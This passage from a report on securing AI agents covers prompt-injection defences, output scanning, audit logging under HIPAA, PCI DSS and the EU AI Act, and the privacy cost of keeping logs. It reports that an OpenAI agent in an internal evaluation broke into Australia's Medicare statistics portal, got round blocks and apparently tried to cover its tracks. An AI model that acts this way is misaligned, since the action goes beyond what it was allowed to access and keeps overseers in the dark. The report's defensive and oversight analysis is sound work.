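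Scanning outgoing data can catch a disclosure regardless of how the injection got in. It can't detect access that sends no data out, and it misses data that leaves through an unscanned channel, as in ReLeak and the shared store behind ChatGPT.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

The healthcare technology company where Maiti found the stray access keys planned four layers of defence for its nine agents:

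- a sandbox that isolates each agent from the machine it runs on
- a separate program that holds the access keys and makes requests for the agent, which never receives the keys
- a network rule that lets each agent contact only listed addresses, and blocks and logs everything else
- labels in the model's input that mark who sent a message and which content is untrusted

The first three work outside the model, so no wording can override their rules. Maiti calls the fourth the most brittle because it relies on the model following instructions.

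The company had not finished building this design when Maiti described it. By 9 March 2026, its machines had a firewall, a log of outgoing connections, a filter on website lookups and written rules for the agents. The sandbox, the key-holding program and the lists of permitted addresses were not yet in place. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated events run from 3 February to 11 March, about five weeks.

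The company also used an AI agent in a tenth role, auditing all nine machines for exposed keys, loose file permissions and inconsistent settings. On 11 March it found four serious cases of exposed credentials on three machines, including the stray keys. Automated procedures fixed all four that day, but several less serious cases of scattered credentials remained open.

None of these findings was an injection. The audit shows what a hijacked agent could reach, which helps limit the damage, but it doesn't detect an attack in progress. The auditing agent is itself a risk because it can log in to every machine. Maiti calls it the fleet's most valuable target and records its actions in a log that it can't alter.

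Maiti matched the planned design to eleven case studies from *Agents of Chaos*. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven, and in the text that it directly protects against nine. The detailed list supports eight. Of the other three, one was harmless cooperation between agents, which needs no defence. The design only partly covers the second, in which people used guilt to push an agent into harming itself, and does not cover the third, interference by the model's provider. Maiti did this matching on paper and gives no success rates for attacks on the finished design.

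The network rule can also miss data sent to services that agents are allowed to contact. Depending on the agents' jobs, these may include GitHub, Slack or Telegram, where an attacker can also have an account. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service in much the same way.

### Wrong conclusions within the permitted task

A false note of specialist consensus, like the one about the newborn, can change the assistant's advice without changing any tool calls, so a check on its actions would not detect the attack. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from what the system prevents.

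Kearns's redesigned report generator in *Why Trust Your Agent?* had the same limit. Attacks on the Covid-19 finding through the patient's record succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 77% in the original design. The success rate for the same kind of attack through the X-ray library fell further, from 48% to 20%. Kearns suggests that library text reached the report-writing agent only in another agent's structured output, whereas the record's free text reached it directly. The logs aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

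A lending agent records a wrongful refusal with the same tool it uses for a correct one. The lender could forbid decisions that depend on untrusted text, but the applicant supplies most of the application, so this rule would stop nearly all decisions.

Kearns proposes applying CaMeL's principle to the contents of a report. After the model finished writing, ordinary software would insert values such as the Covid-19 probability directly from the diagnostic tool, replacing anything an injection had put there. The software would then compare the model's summary with those values and send any mismatch to a reviewer. Kearns has not tested this, and it would work only for values that a trusted tool produces, not for judgements such as whether to withhold a drug from a newborn.

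## Reconstructing an incident, and the privacy limits on monitoring

Every detector misses some attacks, so a clinic or a lender must also be able to work out afterwards what happened. The clinic needs to know whose charts a compromised assistant opened, because it may have to notify those patients. The lender needs to know why it refused an applicant, because the refusal letter must give the true reasons. Guda and colleagues point out that a company with an unregulated chatbot only has to contain a successful injection. A lender also has to correct any false reasons it has already sent.

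Poor records can increase the number of patients the clinic has to treat as affected. If the clinic can show that the assistant opened only 600 charts, it has 600 patients to consider. If it knows only that the assistant followed a stranger's instructions at some point last week, it may have to treat every chart the account could open as affected, because HIPAA puts the burden of proof on the clinic.

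### The duty to keep logs

HIPAA's audit controls standard requires "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems that hold or use electronic PHI. HHS's *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017) confirms that the standard applies to business associates as well as providers. TRICARE's *Audit Controls* (2003), guidance for the US military's health programme, explains that a separate provision of the Security Rule requires organisations to review the records they collect.

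D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, a compliance vendor's summary, points out that the standard does not specify which events to log or what to keep. The clinic has to decide whether to log only that the assistant opened a chart or also the text that prompted the lookup. The Security Rule is more specific about accounts and requires a unique name or number for each user, according to the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site. If several agents share one service account, the chart system logs the same name for all of them.

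PCI DSS requires merchants to enable audit logging on all system components, according to The Art of Service's *HIPAA Security Rule 164.312(b)*, a reference that maps HIPAA to PCI DSS. But a merchant that logs every chat message verbatim may also store card security codes, which PCI DSS forbids.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other high-risk systems have to work out what to record.

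This duty has not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, set new start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The original date was August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

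An assistant that only sorts the clinic's mail probably falls into neither group. A high-risk system already in use on the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that launched an agent in 2026 could therefore run it for years without this duty. Once the rules apply, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

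US bank supervisors have set no comparable rule for agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores applicants but not an agent that reads their documents.

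The exclusion matters less than it may seem, because the guidance is not enforceable and is mainly aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Credit law still applies to the agent's decisions. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has gone further. Guda and colleagues note that its 2026 oversight report treats AI agents as a separate subject for the first time and holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences.

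### What an ordinary agent log lacks

Most agent software keeps logs that help developers find faults, but Guda and colleagues found that none of it produced a record good enough to explain a credit decision to an applicant.

In their system, one agent coordinates four others that check identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, apply the lender's policy on bank transfers, and decide whether an applicant needs extra verification. The software logged the tool calls without the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started with a refused applicant could not reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the refusal.

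The tools had no field for a case number, so the team had to change, retest and revalidate each one. Guda and colleagues conclude that a company should build the link to a case into its tools from the start, because better logging alone can't add it later. The team also had to log the messages between agents, because records of separate model calls could not show which retrieved document had contributed which reason to the decision.

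The clinic could have the same problem. Its chart system logs the assistant's account, a chart number and a time, while the assistant's log contains the receptionist's request and the emails it read. Without a shared number in both logs, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when the assistant is working for several people at once.

Some organisations may not know which agents to log. In the Imprivata survey that Bettelheim reports, 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were being adopted without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

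### One case number for the whole chain

Guda and colleagues reduce the lender's obligations to five rules:

1. Every important step, from a tool call to the final decision, carries the same case number.
2. An agent can use only the tools allowed for its role and task.
3. Every step that depends on a policy uses the version that is approved and in force.
4. The model receives only extracted fields with personal details removed, never raw documents.
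5. From the case number alone, an auditor can recover the tools, policy, masking and factors behind a decision.

Software checks these rules before a decision takes effect. It fetches every event with the case number and looks for gaps in the sequence numbers it assigned when logging them. It confirms that the chain includes a policy, a decision, at least one tool call and a masking record for any use of a model, then tests each step against the rules. If anything is missing or wrong, a person reviews the case. The software also logs each tool call before running it, so a crash partway through still leaves a record of the call.

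Guda and colleagues prove that the check passes a case exactly when all five rules hold, assuming that every tool call and model call goes through the logged path, nobody can alter the log, and the access rules and masking software work correctly. They consider the first assumption the most likely to fail in practice. If a script calls a tool directly, the call gets no log entry and leaves no gap in the sequence, so the check can pass a case that broke the rules. The proof also covers only whether an auditor can reconstruct a decision, so a case that passes can still contain a wrong decision.

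The software searches the log by case number, so looking up a case takes about as long in a large log as in a small one. But a lender that discovers a planted policy has to find every applicant it affected, so it would also need to make the log searchable by document. The log holds the necessary data, since each policy lookup records the document's identifier, the time and a hash of the version. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it.

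After the changes, internal auditors could use the case number to reconstruct the tool calls for any case. The system resolved about four in five cases the same day, whereas a typical case had previously taken two to three days. Human reviewers finished the remaining cases within a week. The team reported these results itself, for one system whose records are confidential. The paper gives no attack or detection rates.

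### An outdated policy that looked normal

The system's most serious failure came from the outdated policy mentioned earlier, not from an attack. The lender's compliance team had dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy arrived automatically, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. The agents kept retrieving the old policy and demanding the extra verification until internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues say the failure may have raised a concern under US rules against unfair treatment of consumers.

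Their account of the approval step is inconsistent. In one place, the delay in approval causes the failure, but in another, the lender adds the approval step afterwards to fix it. In both versions, the agents relied on a document that the software treated as current after the compliance team had replaced it.

The third rule, as first coded, would have passed these cases because the old policy was still the latest approved version. Guda and colleagues propose relying on the dates the compliance team sets for each policy. If a newer version is waiting for approval, the software would send affected cases to a person.

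If someone approved a planted policy by mistake, the agents' log would look much the same. It would show an ordinary search, an approved document and a decision that follows from it, with no error. To find the planted policy, an auditor would have to compare the library with the compliance team's own copy of the policies.

### Twelve weeks before anyone told Medicare

An incident in Australia shows how long discovery and notification can take. An OpenAI agent broke into a government website while working on a task that OpenAI had set. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the task was part of an internal evaluation. The incident was not a prompt injection, because nobody planted text to mislead the agent.

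The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
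|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of an inbox for security tips | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

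OpenAI found the access by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. The Cloud Security Alliance, cited by Bettelheim, found that the agent appeared to have tried to cover its tracks.

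The harm seems to have been limited. The portal held aggregated statistics and no patient histories, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But OpenAI took 54 days to document the access and another 29 to send the email, a delay that would be a serious problem for a hospital that had to tell patients. The affected agency learned of the access only because the company running the agent still had records of the agent's actions.

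The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they could choose whether to notify anyone. In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. There were 18, including mandatory reporting within set time limits, according to the Romanian news report *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* from Știrile ProTV. The government plans to introduce legislation next year.

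### When the log is itself regulated data

A full conversation log is the most useful evidence for an investigator, but it also contains copies of patients' charts, which any person or agent with access to the log can read. If the investigator uses a language model to search the log, that model is also exposed to any injections stored there.

Sending text to an outside detection service creates further obligations. If the text contains PHI, the vendor becomes the clinic's business associate and is directly bound by the Security Rule (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). The clinic needs a contract with the vendor, and a leak at the vendor could expose the clinic's patients. Under the GDPR, the vendor becomes a processor, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf, which also requires a contract. If the vendor processes the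 text outside the European Economic Area, the clinic must meet the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

Privacy law also limits how much text the clinic may keep or share. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard exempts uses of PHI that HIPAA itself requires, which might cover some logging. But because the audit controls standard doesn't specify what to log, a clinic would struggle to argue that HIPAA requires it to keep every conversation in full.

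The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act allows for those limits in Article 19, which requires providers to keep logs for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

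Deleting logs early can destroy evidence before anyone knows to look for it. When OpenAI's email arrived on day 83, Services Australia would have had no logs left from June if it had deleted them after 60 days. The risk is greatest with poisoned libraries and agent memories, because the damage comes long after the poisoned content is planted.

### Ways to expose less, and what they cost in detection

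The clinic can run its detector on its own machines, so the text never leaves them and no vendor becomes a business associate. But it may then have to do without the strongest commercial models as judges. In Pai's tests, a small open model did far worse than a commercial one on disguised injections. A small detector trained for the job, like Rai's, can still do well on the kinds of attack in its training data. The clinic would also miss the updates a vendor can make for every customer after an attack on one of them.

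Another option is to mask the text before an outside model reads it. Software replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders and keeps the list that links the placeholders to people. Guda and colleagues did this for their decision model and also removed free text. The agent then couldn't decide cases that depended on information outside the extracted fields, so people had to handle them.

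Masking text can remove evidence that a detector needs. If the software replaces every email address with the same placeholder, the detector can't distinguish a chart sent to the patient's surgeon from one sent to a stranger. Labelling each address as internal, known or new would preserve some of that difference. Masking would also hide a canary, such as the name of a fake patient, so the software has to check for canaries first. Removing free text altogether may protect the model from an injection but leave the detector no evidence of the attempt. Masking software also makes mistakes, especially in clinicians' notes. Guda and colleagues did not measure how masking affects detection.

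The clinic can also log hashes of the text instead of the text itself. When a tool call finishes, the software that Guda and colleagues describe logs the tool's name, the policy version, and hashes of the input and output. If the clinic still has the original email, an investigator can compute its hash and compare it with the log to confirm that it is the one the assistant read. The investigator can search the log for the same hash to find other sessions that read an identical text.

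If the original text is gone, it can't be recovered from its hash, so nobody can read the injection or run a better detector on it later. The investigator can tell from a different hash that a web page has changed, but not what it said before. Even a small rewording changes the hash, so searching for matching hashes would miss the rewritten copies that agents make in their memories. Hashes also protect short values poorly. Someone who obtained the log could hash every possible phone number and look for matches, unless the software added a secret key to the calculation.

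The clinic can keep some kinds of evidence longer than others. Chart numbers and the names of the fields the assistant opened are enough to identify the patients affected. They are still PHI, but they reveal much less than a full conversation, so keeping them for a long time is easier to justify. To find out why the assistant opened those charts, an investigator needs the text it had read, such as an email or a retrieved passage. The clinic could encrypt that text and delete it after a few months, or later if a detector raises an alert. If an attack goes unnoticed until after the deletion, the clinic could still tell patients that the assistant opened their charts, but it might never learn whose instructions the assistant was following.
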